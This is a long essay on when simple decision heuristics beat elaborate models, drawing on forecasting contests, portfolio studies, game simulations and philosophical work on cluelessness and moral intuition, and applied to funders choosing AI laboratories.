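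In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared two simple rules, take-the-best and tallying, with regression on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Ten of the data sets came from a textbook on regression. Each task was to predict which of two things scored higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had more dropouts. The researchers fitted each method to part of the data and tested it on the rest. Take-the-best was right 71% of the time, tallying 69% and regression 68%, although regression had fitted the first part of the data better than tallying had. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while the other methods used 7.7.

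Gigerenzer's group asked experienced decision theorists to predict the result, and they consistently expected take-the-best to score 5 to 10 percentage points below regression. Its actual lead of three points is small, but it is remarkable that the rule was not behind. Ordinary regression is also easy to beat when data are scarce, because it has no built-in protection against overfitting.

In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with stronger competing methods, including a small neural network, at judging which of two cities is larger. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, and fell behind when they had learned from more. Henry Brighton later found that Chater's team had scored the methods on all the cities, including those they had learned from, which favored methods that had in effect memorized the answers. When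 he scored them only on new cities, take-the-best was ahead at every sample size. He found similar results across the 20 data sets.

Researchers have also found that, as a rough guide, tallying does well when even the best formula explains no more than half of the variation, the cues overlap, and there are at most ten past cases per cue. A strategist with eight cues and a dozen comparable laboratories would have only 1.5 cases per cue. But to tally the cues, she needs to know whether each one counts for or against. Hardly anyone would get this wrong when judging a town's size by whether it has a football team, but people who work on AI strategy disagree about whether it is a good or a bad sign that a safety-minded laboratory also builds some of the most capable models.

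### Equal division against optimised portfolios

The best-known test of a simple rule in investing is of the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among N assets. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared it with 14 models for choosing a portfolio, most of them designed to cope with scarce data. They used seven sets of monthly returns, and for each month a model could learn only from earlier months. They found that none of the 14 had consistently better risk-adjusted returns than the 1/N rule.

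An investor who wants the best portfolio has to estimate how much each asset will return, how much that return fluctuates, and how it moves with the return of every other asset. That takes 25 + 25 + 300 = 350 estimates for 25 assets, and 1,325 for 50. DeMiguel and his colleagues calculated that, in conditions like those of the American stock market, models that rely on these estimates would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat dividing the money equally among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. No stock market has stayed stable for that long, so waiting to collect more data would not solve the problem.

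Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington disputed this in 2010. They argued that the models had failed because they estimated future returns from short stretches of recent data. When Kritzman and his colleagues used longer records, or even made-up but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division. On their account, an investor with sensible background knowledge, which the original contest had not given the models, can do better than equal division.

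Equal division needs no data, but it also depends on a judgment about which options count as distinct. A saver who splits her money equally between one bond fund and nine technology funds has put 90% of it into technology. A funder of AI work who divides her budget equally between research, policy and new laboratories gives laboratories a third. If she lists four laboratories separately, they get two thirds.

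### The stable-world principle and the flu

Gigerenzer makes a bolder claim about changing conditions than about scarce data. His account of his research, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Director Emeritus Gerd Gigerenzer*, sets out a "stable-world principle" that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data. He gives the examples of chess and Go, whose rules will be the same tomorrow. Where the future may differ unexpectedly from the past, he thinks people should simplify and discard old data.

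His favorite demonstration is a contest to estimate flu. In 2009 engineers at Google published a method, called Google Flu Trends, for estimating how many visits to American doctors were due to flu. They had gone through 50 million search queries and picked 45 variables that tracked the official figures from 2003 to 2007. The method did very well in its first test. Then swine flu broke out in the spring and summer of 2009, and the estimates were far too low, because flu had always been a winter disease in the training data. Google's engineers raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015, after two more revisions.

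*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared all of Google Flu Trends' estimates with a simple rule, which predicts that the share of doctor visits that are for flu will be the same this week as last week. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. In each of the country's ten regions, the rule had the smaller error in most weeks. Searches prompted by news about flu could distort Google's estimates, but they had no effect on the rule, which used only doctors' reports.

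This comparison makes the rule look slightly more accurate than it was, because the researchers used the final, revised official figures, which no forecaster would have had at the time. With the first-release figures, where available, the errors were 0.27 for the rule and 0.42 for Google. A regression on the previous week's figure, with only two numbers to estimate, did a little better than the rule, with an error of 0.24.

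In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Castle (2021) accepts the result but thinks the rule won because it adapts quickly, and that its simplicity had little to do with it. Suppose the share of flu visits has hovered around 2% for years and suddenly jumps to 5%. A forecaster who relies on the old average will be about 3 points too low every week until she notices the change. A forecaster who uses the latest figure will make the same error in the first week, but her next forecast will start from 5%.

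Always predicting the long-run average is about as simple as a rule can be, and it fails badly in this example. But when the figures only fluctuate around a stable 2%, the latest-figure rule's squared errors are on average twice as large as those of the long-run average, because it carries last week's fluctuation into this week's forecast. The latest-figure rule also forecasts too low during exponential growth. If cases double every week, its forecast is always half the true number. A strategist who assumed that next year's AI systems will be about as capable as this year's could make the same mistake.

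Castle thinks careful statisticians can also prevent overfitting. If they test 10,000 candidate variables, and each irrelevant one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, they will keep about one irrelevant variable on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues, in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), answer that Google cut 50 million search terms to 45 and its flu predictions still failed. They also doubt that any such filter can deal with an unforeseen shock. When they let their own rule follow the latest trend, its accuracy hardly changed.

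Castle's explanation of the result seems the stronger one. The flu contest shows that discounting older data quickly can help when conditions shift, and some elaborate models can be built to do that. The contest gives much less support to simple rules that never adapt, such as backing only laboratories whose boards can dismiss the chief executive.

### Where elaborate methods win

Castle also points to the M4 competition, in which entrants forecast 100,000 time series. The winner, Slawek Smyl, combined a traditional smoothing method with a neural network. In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor grant that machine-learning methods often struggle to beat simple benchmarks when a series is short and noisy. They suggest training one model on many series at once, so that it can learn from the others what can't be learned from a short series alone. This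 is a way to overcome scarce data that the early contests didn't allow for, but it requires many series similar to the one being forecast.

Other comparisons fit the stable-world principle quite well. William Sherden concluded in 1998 that economists were better than simple rules at forecasting very stable quantities, such as government spending, and worse at forecasting very volatile ones, such as interest rates. They did about as well as the rules on economic growth, which lies in between.

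In 2007 Robin Hogarth and Natalia Karelaia used statistical theory and simulations to study how the accuracy of several simple rules depends on the environment. A rule that relies on one cue does well if that cue matters far more than the others. If a founder's record, the laboratory's board and its security all matter about equally, someone who looks only at the record ignores most of the useful information and would do better by tallying. If the record matters far more than the rest, tallying lets two trivial cues outweigh it. Hogarth and Karelaia concluded that simple rules are easy to carry out, but that people need knowledge to tell when to use each one. Someone facing an unfamiliar problem has little of that knowledge.

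### How the rules earned their reputation

Some of the contests took place under conditions that no strategist will have. The table adds three to those above. The first compared a rule managers use, which treats customers as lost if they have bought nothing for nine months, with a statistical model of purchases. In a test with an airline, the rule misjudged 23% of customers and the model 27%. With a clothing firm the figures were 17% and 25%, and with an online music seller the two tied. In the second, a collaboration between Gigerenzer's group and the Bank of England, a short series of yes-or-no questions did about as well as regression at identifying the banks that failed in the 2008 crisis. The third is the historian Allan Lichtman's tally for predicting American presidential elections.

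| Contest | Scored trials | How soon the score came | Did conditions change between learning and test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best, tallying and regression | Many pairs in each of 20 data sets | At once, from known outcomes | No, both parts came from the same data |
| Take-the-best and machine learning on city sizes | Many pairs of cities | At once, from known outcomes | No |
| Equal division and optimised portfolios | More than 100 months in each of seven data sets | Within a month, or at once from old records | Yes, markets moved |
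| Latest flu figure and Google Flu Trends | About 440 weeks | About a week | Yes, swine flu arrived and search habits changed |
| Nine-month rule and purchase model | At least 2,330 customers per firm | At once, from old records | Possibly, the test used later purchases |
| M4 forecasting competition | 100,000 series | When the contest closed | Possibly, the test used later figures |
| Yes-or-no questions and regression on bank failures | Many banks, but one crisis | At once, from known failures | No, the banks all came from the same crisis |
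| Lichtman's election tally | Nine elections from 1984 to 2016 | Up to four years | Yes |
| Ways of playing strategic games (below) | 25,000 games in each environment | At once, by computer | There was nothing to learn |

Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test that bear on the last column. In an out-of-sample test, researchers draw the learning cases and the test cases at random from the same population. In an out-of-population test, which is much harder, the test cases come from a different population, such as another country or the future, and complete surprises are possible. Take-the-best won its contests in out-of-sample tests, so those wins support simple rules when data are scarce but are little evidence for them when conditions change. The portfolio and flu contests are better evidence on change.

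A rule may need little data to set up, but the evidence in almost every row comes from many scored trials. Equal division needs no data to set up, but anyone who trusts it because it beat 14 models is relying on hundreds of months of recorded returns. The latest-figure rule needs only one number to make a forecast, but it took more than eight years of weekly reports to show that its forecasts were good. The managers who settled on nine months could see every month which customers came back, so even the number in their rule probably came from plentiful feedback.

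Lichtman's tally shows that a rule's reliability is harder to establish when results come slowly. He based it on the elections from 1860 to 1980 and has not had to change it since. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit it with predicting every election from 1984 to 2016. That count is somewhat generous, since Al Gore, his choice in 2000, won only the popular vote, and Donald Trump, his choice in 2016, won only the presidency. In 2024 Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, and she lost. After four decades people still dispute how good the tally is, although everyone knows who took office each time. A funder who used a simple rule to choose laboratories would have fewer trials than Lichtman and no equally clear outcome to check the choices against.

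### Intelligent opponents

Towns, viruses and share prices do not try to outwit the person predicting them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected in 2003 that Gigerenzer's contests rarely involved competitors who respond to what one does, and that simple rules will go wrong in exactly those cases. He wrote, "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." AI strategy has many such competitors. Laboratories watch one another, and governments react to one another's announcements.

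Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, put this objection to the test with simulated games. Two players choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, and never meet again. One of their examples looks like this, with the first player's payoff given before the second player's:

| | Second player: Left | Second player: Center | Second player: Right |
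|---|---|---|---|
| First player: Up | 58, 57 | 32, 89 | 94, 41 |
| First player: Middle | 34, 46 | 23, 31 | 37, 16 |
| First player: Down | 70, 74 | 41, 12 | 23, 53 |

The simple rule called Level-1 ignores the opponent's payoffs. A first player who uses it averages her own payoffs in each row, which gives about 61 for Up, 31 for Middle and 45 for Down, so she plays Up. A more strategic first player predicts the opponent's choice. If the second player also averages his own payoffs, he gets 59 for Left, 44 for Center and 37 for Right, so he plays Left. Against Left, Down gives her 70 and Up gives her 58. Down and Left also form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing alone. Game theorists traditionally regard equilibrium play as the rational solution.

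Spiliopoulos and Hertwig set ten strategies against one another: equilibrium play, random choice and eight heuristics that people use in experiments. They varied the number of choices from 2 to 20, hid up to 80% of the payoffs, and made the players' interests conflict, coincide or do neither. They ran 25,000 randomly generated games in each environment. They scored each strategy by its average payoff against all the strategies, and separately by its payoff against its most damaging opponent.

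On the first measure, Level-1 averaged 27.4 across all environments, compared with 21.2 for equilibrium play and 1.3 for random choice. Only a slightly more careful version of Level-1 did better, at 27.7. When interests conflicted, the case Sterelny worried about, Level-1 still averaged 16.0, compared with 1.9 for equilibrium play.

However, the comparison put equilibrium play at a disadvantage. Many games have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single choice, and in those games the simulated equilibrium player chose at random. Of the largest games with conflicting interests, 93% had no such equilibrium. In games that did have one, equilibrium play's average score was among the highest.

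Level-1 did less well on worst-case scores. When interests conflicted, it scored −23.5 against its most harmful opponent, which is worse than the −15.3 of random choice. Another simple rule, maxmin, did best there with a score of 3.8. Maxmin picks the option whose worst result is least bad. These results contradict the general claim that simple rules fail against intelligent opponents, since some simple rule did well under almost every condition. But a player who chose the wrong simple rule for a hostile opponent did worse than by choosing at random, and to choose the right one she would have had to know beforehand how hostile the opponent was.

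Sterelny could also reply that none of these opponents was very intelligent, since each followed a fixed policy and did not adjust to the other player. People who want something from a rule-follower do adjust. The report from the Max Planck Institute recommends simple, transparent rules to central banks partly because they make it easier to detect when banks game them, but transparency also helps banks see what they need to game. If a funder announces that she will back only laboratories whose boards can dismiss the chief executive, founders who want her money can set up such a board and fill it with friends. Even if the rule picked out careful laboratories before she announced it, it might stop doing so within a year.

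## The view that simple rules are rational even when long-run effects cannot be known

A funder who can't tell whether her rule picks out careful laboratories still has to choose. Thorstad and Mogensen argue that deciding by a simple rule can be rational even when nobody knows its long-run effects. They begin with a much smaller decision, whether to get out of bed.

### The trouble with getting up

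Longtermists hold that the far future matters a great deal morally, and many think most of an option's expected value comes from its long-term effects. Thorstad and Mogensen point out that this would apply to small choices too. Someone who gets up early may write more that day, and the extra work has a tiny chance of influencing a student who later governs a country. Since humanity could last for billions of years, that tiny chance could matter more than all the other effects of getting up early.

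Someone deciding whether to get up early is clueless about the long-run effects. She doesn't know whether they will make the future better or worse, or by how much, and she can't put useful odds on it. Thorstad and Mogensen see two problems here. The first is decision paralysis, because if most of an option's value lies in effects she can't estimate, it is unclear how she could rationally choose at all. The second is demandingness, because a serious attempt to estimate the effects would take years, far longer than she has to decide.

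They reject the usual ways out, most of which fail fairly quickly.

| Proposal | Thorstad and Mogensen's objection |
|---|---|
| Gather evidence before acting | This takes even more effort, and gathering evidence also has unknown long-run effects |
| Give each outcome a precise probability and maximise expected value | The answer can depend on whether a chance is 1 in 10¹⁴ or 1 in 10¹⁶, which nobody can judge |
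| Assume that the unknown effects cancel out | People usually have some evidence on both sides, and an exact balance would be a striking coincidence |
| Treat tiny probabilities as zero | Nobody knows where the cutoff should be, or which effects fall below it |

A subtler proposal is to use a range of probabilities instead of one, but it is then hard to find a satisfactory rule for choosing between acts. A rule that allows any act that is best on at least one probability in the range may allow someone who cannot know the long-run effects of her acts to poison pigeons instead of going to work. If an act must be best on every probability, the rule may allow her neither to get up nor to stay in bed. Other rules give no answer in most cases, or consider only the best and worst expected values.

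### How to decide and what to choose

Thorstad and Mogensen then describe three decisions where they think it is fairly clear how to proceed. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather substantial evidence, compare many options and build detailed models of their long-term consequences. Someone with five hundred dollars should let a larger organisation choose if possible, and otherwise follow a hurried version of the same process. Someone deciding whether to get up should gather no evidence and choose quickly, based only on the short-term consequences.

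These verdicts concern procedural rationality, which is about how people decide. Herbert Simon distinguished it from substantive rationality, which is about what they choose. *The zetetic turn and the procedural turn* (Thorstad 2022) quotes Simon's definition of procedural rationality as "the effectiveness, in light of human cognitive powers and limitations, of the procedures" people use to choose.

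A sceptic might reply that a procedure is rational only if it leads to the rational choice, so someone who is clueless about the choice must also be clueless about the procedure. Thorstad and Mogensen answer with the example of Frank, an investor who makes the rational choice in an irrational way. His evidence favors buying shares in a certain company, but he buys them only because mysterious voices in his head told him to.

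The sceptic might say instead that a procedure is rational if it would be rational to decide to use it. One objection to this is based on an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to kill his children. If the man could make himself temporarily mad, he would have good reason to do so, because the robber could no longer coerce him and would have no need to silence him as a witness. But the way the man made decisions while mad would still be irrational.

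If they are right, people can know how to decide without knowing which option is best, so it can be rational to get up without predicting the effects over the next billion years. But the distinction doesn't show that any particular heuristic is a good procedure, which by Simon's definition has to be effective. Someone can find out within a week whether her way of deciding when to get up makes her late for work, but a funder can't find out in a similar way whether her method of choosing laboratories makes the world safer.

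### Evidence that the procedures work

Thorstad and Mogensen support the claim that heuristics are effective by citing the success of name recognition in predicting tennis matches and by making the same argument from bias and variance as Gigerenzer and Brighton. Their own example is a model of how many miles a car will last, which would probably predict worse if it included the driver's weight.

They list seven considerations that bear on how much attention a decision-maker should give to long-term effects. Three concern effort:

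- the cost of deciding
- how predictable the effects are
- how much is at stake

The other four concern accuracy:

- the number of variables a model needs
- the number of extra assumptions it makes
- errors in estimating its inputs
- whether anyone can test it

A model of the far future does badly on all four. For example, someone estimating the value of preventing extinction might assume a particular relationship between the speed of space travel, the density of nearby planets and the size of the future population, despite having very little data on any of them. Statisticians normally control overfitting by comparing a model's predictions with new observations, but nobody has observed the long-term effects of anything similar.

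This is a good reason to distrust the model, but it doesn't test the heuristic. The evidence that heuristics work comes from tennis and other tasks with known outcomes. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* objects that this evidence is irrelevant when the main danger is a model that leaves out something important. The verdicts on the three cases are also intuitions, which Thorstad and Mogensen ask readers to accept for the sake of argument.

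"Heuristics for clueless agents" reaches a narrower conclusion than its title may suggest. It concludes that people with substantial resources can probably do better by building detailed models of projects meant to influence the long-term future. A foundation considering a large grant to an AI laboratory is much more like the person with a billion dollars than the person in bed. Anyone who cites the paper in support of a simple rule for such grants would have to explain why the foundation shouldn't build a detailed model.

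### Heuristics for institutions

Thorstad's later paper, *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, is more relevant to a foundation. It argues that several methods analysts have developed for deep uncertainty are heuristics, and that they are often rational for institutions. In scenario planning, which Royal Dutch Shell used to manage long-term investments, planners consider two to four possible futures. In info-gap decision theory, analysts start from a best guess and work out how wrong it could be before the result became unsatisfactory. The earlier calculation gave a new laboratory a 10% chance of raising standards. That chance could be just over four percentage points lower before the expected value fell below zero.

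A third method, robust decisionmaking, comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Analysts usually carry it out on a computer with a great many futures, in roughly these steps:

1. Build a model of the situation and list some options.
2. Generate a wide range of plausible futures.
3. Score every option in every future.
4. Use the failures to devise better options and to revise the set of futures.
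5. Repeat until the improvements become small or the analysis becomes too expensive.

A funder could do a small version by hand. Suppose she is choosing whether to fund a new laboratory now or scholarships, and considers three futures. She scores each option by its regret, which is how much less value it has than the best option in the same future. The table gives the value of each option, with its regret in brackets.

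| | Rivals copy the laboratory's safeguards | The laboratory is careful but rivals ignore it | The laboratory breaks its promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the laboratory now | 500 (0) | 0 (100) | −300 (400) |
| Fund scholarships | 100 (400) | 100 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Fund the laboratory in stages | 350 (150) | 20 (80) | −30 (130) |

At first she has only the top two options, and both have a largest regret of 400. Funding the laboratory now does worst if the laboratory breaks its promises, so she looks for an option with less regret in that future. She settles on a small first payment, with the rest to follow after two years if the laboratory has kept its promises. This option's largest regret is 150, so she prefers it, without having to say how likely any of the futures is.

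Then a colleague suggests a fourth future, in which rivals respond to the laboratory's launch by cutting their safety tests. Suppose that in this future funding the laboratory now would be worth −600, funding it in stages −500, and scholarships still 100. The regrets are then 700, 600 and 0, which makes scholarships the option with the smallest maximum regret, 400.

Her answer therefore depends on whether the fourth future is plausible enough to include, which looks like a judgment of probability. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) discuss a similar worry about robust satisficing, the norm of looking for an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. The worry is that the norm seems sensible only because people tacitly rely on probabilities that deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. Even if this is correct, the method still helped the funder by leading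 her to think of paying in stages.

Thorstad counts methods like robust decisionmaking as heuristics because they ignore some information and draw only some of the conclusions that the remaining information would support. They also tell people how to look for options and when to stop looking, whereas traditional decision theory focuses on the final choice. But they are hardly simple rules, since robust decisionmaking can require special software and months of consultation. It wouldn't suit someone who wanted a rule that any outsider could apply.

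His main argument that the methods are effective is that they suit the institutions that use them, which have money and analysts, deliberate in groups, and face high stakes. He also suggests that the methods are likely to work because they developed in such institutions, much as people's way of catching balls is likely to work because it evolved. This is weak evidence, since many bad management methods also developed in large organisations.

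Thorstad also argues that calculating expected utility may be a poor way for institutions to find the right act, even if the right act is always the one with the highest expected utility. A parent who calculated the expected utility of every kindness to her children would probably make the family colder and everyone in it worse off. Under deep uncertainty, a good enough calculation would take enormous resources, and Thorstad reports that many reputable consultants refuse to attempt one because they can't build a reliable model.

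*Reasons-based choice and cluelessness* sketches a different procedure for people who have reasons on both sides and no principled way to compare them. They give those reasons a net weight of zero and decide based on their other reasons. A funder who couldn't compare a laboratory's good influence on its rivals with its contribution to the AI race would ignore both. She might then decide based on how many young researchers the laboratory would train, which is easier to estimate but probably much less important.

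### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Holden Karnofsky came to distrust large calculations while comparing charities. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he contrasts two ways of making a decision. A sequence thinker breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever they imply together. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits the weight of any uncertain one, however large the benefit it implies.

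He gives the example of one charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus and another that does research to make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then reduces both estimates to allow for her doubts. She halves the vaccination estimate twice, which leaves a quarter of it. She cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. The space charity still wins if her original estimate for it was more than 2,000 times her original estimate for vaccination, which it could easily be with so many future lives at stake. The cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one point in favor of that charity. She gives more weight to the vaccination charity's better organisation, its support from experts and the good record of similar charities, so she chooses vaccination.

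Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one bad guess can ruin the conclusion. The economist Robin Hanson once defended cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, with ten claims that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If all ten are 80% likely and independent, the chance that they all hold is about 11%. If the true probability of one claim is only 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 750,000.

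Karnofsky also imagines someone who knows she is drunk and has thought of an argument for jumping from a height. She could give the argument less weight because she is drunk, but she would be deciding how much less while drunk. She would do better to refuse to do anything so unusual, however beneficial it seems. He thinks nearly everyone should be somewhat wary of their own reasoning in this way when they contemplate something strange and consequential.

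Part of his argument is that keeping to common-sense morality often turns out unexpectedly well. He expects most effects of altruistic acts to come from factors that haven't occurred to anyone, which no list of outcomes can include. He thinks expert opinion and ordinary moral rules are often good guides to these effects. As a warning, he mentions violent fanatics who let one overriding goal justify terrible acts.

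Karnofsky doesn't count cases, and a fair count would be hard. People remember lies that ended in scandal better than lies that did no harm, and they may never hear about lies that worked. He admits that respect for what seems normal can also lead people to go along with deeply wrong beliefs.

In reply to the post, Nick Beckstead worried that cluster thinking could let trivial certainties outweigh an uncertain disaster. For example, an engineer should be able to refuse to go along with a plan because of a speculative risk of nuclear meltdown, even if refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy. Robert Wiblin, another reader, thought that cluster thinking would fail less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures would come where the stakes were highest. Karnofsky disagreed, and said that examples like the drunk's were meant to show sequence thinking going wrong in plainly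 irrational ways.

Helen Toner pointed out that someone who produces a new reason whenever an old one fails may be rationalising. Karnofsky agreed that it is often hard to tell and said that he makes mistakes in both directions. This is a serious weakness of cluster thinking, because the weights come from the thinker's own judgment and an outsider can't apply them to past cases. It is much easier to check whether someone follows a common-sense rule such as "do not deceive".

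He still uses calculation. He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, which is better at producing new ideas and exposing them to criticism. He uses it heavily to investigate a question but usually prefers cluster thinking for the final choice.

### Calculation has no track record either

Nobody has tested simple rules or explicit calculations in AI strategy on long-run outcomes, so the critics' objection that simple rules are untested applies to calculations too. A calculation also usually has more inputs to get wrong. Karlan (2020) argues that people often reason more accurately with heuristics than they would if they tried to follow more ideal rules. If so, a funder should compare a simple rule with the calculation she would really make, including its mistakes.

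Suppose she estimates the value of two grants, each as a product of five independent factors, such as the chance that the project succeeds and the number of developers it would influence. Each factor is uncertain by a factor of two at one standard deviation on a log scale. This means that the true figure has about a 68% chance of lying between half and double her estimate. If she measures errors in doublings, each factor has a standard deviation of 1. The squares of the standard deviations add up, so

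error in one grant's estimate = √5 ≈ 2.24 doublings

error in the comparison = √(5 + 5) = √10 ≈ 3.16 doublings.

She estimates that the first grant is three times as good as the second. That is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 doublings, or only half a standard deviation (1.58 ÷ 3.16 ≈ 0.50). If she starts with a flat prior, which treats every ratio between the grants as equally likely on the log scale, and the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 69% chance that the first grant is really better. To be 90% sure, she would need to estimate that the first grant was about 17 times as good.

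A flat prior tends to overstate how reliable the calculation is, because it treats a thousandfold difference between grants as no less likely than a twofold one. If she expects real differences to be about as large as her errors, the 69% falls to 64%. But some factors may be the same for both grants, such as the chance that very capable AI arrives within ten years, and errors in those cancel out in the comparison. If three of the five factors are shared, the figure rises to 79%.

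A calculated threefold advantage deserves much less confidence than people might give it, but picking the better grant 69% of the time is still clearly better than a coin toss. A simple rule would have to pick the better grant more often than that to beat the calculation. Nobody knows how often a rule of backing only laboratories whose boards can dismiss the chief executive would do so.

Using fewer inputs doesn't always help. Suppose that, over many pairs of grants, the real differences in each factor are about as large as the errors in comparing it. Choosing the grant with the higher estimated product of all five factors will be right 75% of the time, compared with only 60% for choosing on a single factor. Ignoring a factor means assuming that the two grants are equal on it, which may be a worse guess than a rough estimate. Leaving out one of the five factors improves the choice only if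 the errors in it are nearly twice as large as the real differences.

These figures rest on the assumptions that the funder has thought of every factor that matters and that her errors are equally likely in either direction. If she already wants to fund the laboratory, she might raise each of its five factors by a quarter, which would hardly look dishonest. Since 1.25⁵ is about 3.05, that alone would produce the threefold advantage.

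### Reasons other than accuracy

A funder might follow a rule partly to resist her own self-serving reasoning. If she sets a standard before any proposals arrive, she has less room to adjust it for a friend. She can recognize that temptation without knowing the long-run results of her grants, and after a few years she can check whether the rule ever made her refuse something she wanted to fund. But she would need the long-run results to find out whether the refusals were good decisions.

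Some rules limit losses even without feedback. A foundation that never puts more than 5% of its budget into one grant can't lose more than 5% of its budget on that grant, as a matter of arithmetic. The rule doesn't limit harm outside the foundation, since even a small grant could help start a company that makes everyone less safe. To know that a rule prevents this kind of harm, the foundation would need evidence about what such companies do.

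Rules can also make people predictable to others. A laboratory is more likely to share bad news with a funder who always keeps confidences, and a regulator can plan around a company that always reports its accidents. This requires feedback that people in AI strategy can get. Partners can see within months or a few years whether someone follows a rule, and that person can see whether partners trust them more.

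A rule can limit a funder's losses, make her predictable and make it hard for her to favor her friends, yet still be useless for choosing laboratories. An example is a rule of giving only small grants, and only to laboratories whose names begin with a vowel.

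## The view that an unfamiliar problem removes the reason to trust a rule

Most of the evidence that heuristics work comes from problems that people have faced many times. In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene (2014) argues that people shouldn't expect to have good moral instincts about problems that neither they nor their ancestors have faced. In *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), who writes about how altruists should act when they can't foresee the effects of their actions, extends similar doubt to simple rules and explicit calculation.

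### No cognitive miracles

Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic emotional responses are quick and usually good enough. Conscious reasoning is slower but can handle situations that the automatic settings don't suit.

Greene thinks automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them. People may fear snakes because of their biological ancestors' experience, and guns because of what earlier generations learned, even if no gun has ever harmed them. They also learn from their own mistakes, such as touching a hot stove. Greene calls a problem unfamiliar if people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of it. He knows of no other source for the information that good automatic responses depend on, so he thinks reliable instincts about an unfamiliar problem would be a "cognitive miracle". Under his No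 Cognitive Miracles Principle, people who face unfamiliar moral problems should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning.

Greene suspects that climate change, global terrorism and global poverty are unfamiliar in this sense. Deciding whether to fund a frontier AI laboratory seems at least as unfamiliar. Freiman's *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition* reports Greene's later advice that people can generally trust intuition in everyday local matters but should reason more critically about unfamiliar or controversial ones, especially large institutional problems.

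The principle applies to intuitions, so it doesn't directly count against a simple rule such as equal division, which a funder can apply without relying on intuition. But people often adopt a rule because it feels right, and the support for "do not deceive" comes largely from the kinds of experience that Greene lists.

Greene uses the principle against such rules. In studies of brain activity, he and his colleagues found that judgments based on duties went with more activity in regions linked to emotion, while judgments based on the best overall consequences went with more in regions linked to conscious reasoning. He concludes that people should lean towards judging by consequences when a problem is unfamiliar. Someone who accepted this might give less weight to her discomfort about misleading a regulator if she thought the deception would make AI safer.

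### What counts as unfamiliar

Misleading a regulator about AI is only partly a new problem. Nobody has much experience of how the regulator's decision would affect AI development, but people have lied to officials for a very long time.

Dale (2020) argues in *Neurons and normativity* that this difficulty is general. Greene treats learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, but a new driver already knows how to judge distances, follow moving objects and read signs, and she has probably been a passenger since childhood. If culture can teach people to fear guns, it can also teach them a good deal about cars. But every decision is also new in some respect, because circumstances never repeat exactly. Dale finds no useful line between familiar and unfamiliar problems and concludes that philosophers should abandon the distinction.

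This view seems too strong, since even partial familiarity can be useful. The harder problem is telling which old lessons apply to a new case. The lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles* describe someone who has never seen a cartoon. Her ancestors saw very few moving drawings, yet she follows the action easily because her quick assumptions about how objects move also work for drawings. Predicting this would require understanding how the quick process works, and psychologists arguably don't understand how moral intuition works.

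Greene suggests using disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. If two well-informed people disagree about what to do, the instincts of at least one of them are wrong, and unless they can reliably tell whose, both should distrust their own. This test assumes that both sides know the relevant facts. In the dispute among thoughtful people over whether a safety-minded laboratory should build frontier models, neither side does. Two funders with identical moral instincts could still disagree because they make different predictions about how the laboratory's rivals will react.

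Hogarth's conditions, representative experience and valid feedback, are easier to apply here, as *Cognitive Miracles* also suggests. We can check whether an intuition meets them without understanding how it works.

### Railton's defence of intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that researchers such as Greene have underrated intuition. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he draws on neuroscience research suggesting that the emotional system behind intuition learns flexibly and keeps updating a person's sense of which options are good.

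His main example is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented overwhelming evidence, but senses that she isn't persuading the jury. On instinct, she drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart, and wins. She couldn't have justified the change beforehand, but her instinct drew on years of experience in court.

Railton gives a similar defence of a reaction that psychologists have treated as irrational. In a well-known story, an adult brother and sister have sex once, with several forms of birth control, and nothing bad comes of it. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why. Railton replies that the pair were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, and that people may sense this recklessness even though the story ends well. A grantmaker's unease about a well-argued plan could likewise come from experience she can't put into words, and in that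 case the unease would be a reason to look at the plan again.

Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepts most of this and calls the disagreement one of emphasis. He agrees that learning can produce sophisticated intuitions, but only with good data, meaning a representative set of cases, and a good trainer, meaning something that rewards and punishes in line with the learner's real goals. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may be prepared to fish in the Mediterranean, but probably not through the ice in Manitoba. She also won't learn to catch the right fish if she wants tasty ones and her instructor wants large ones.

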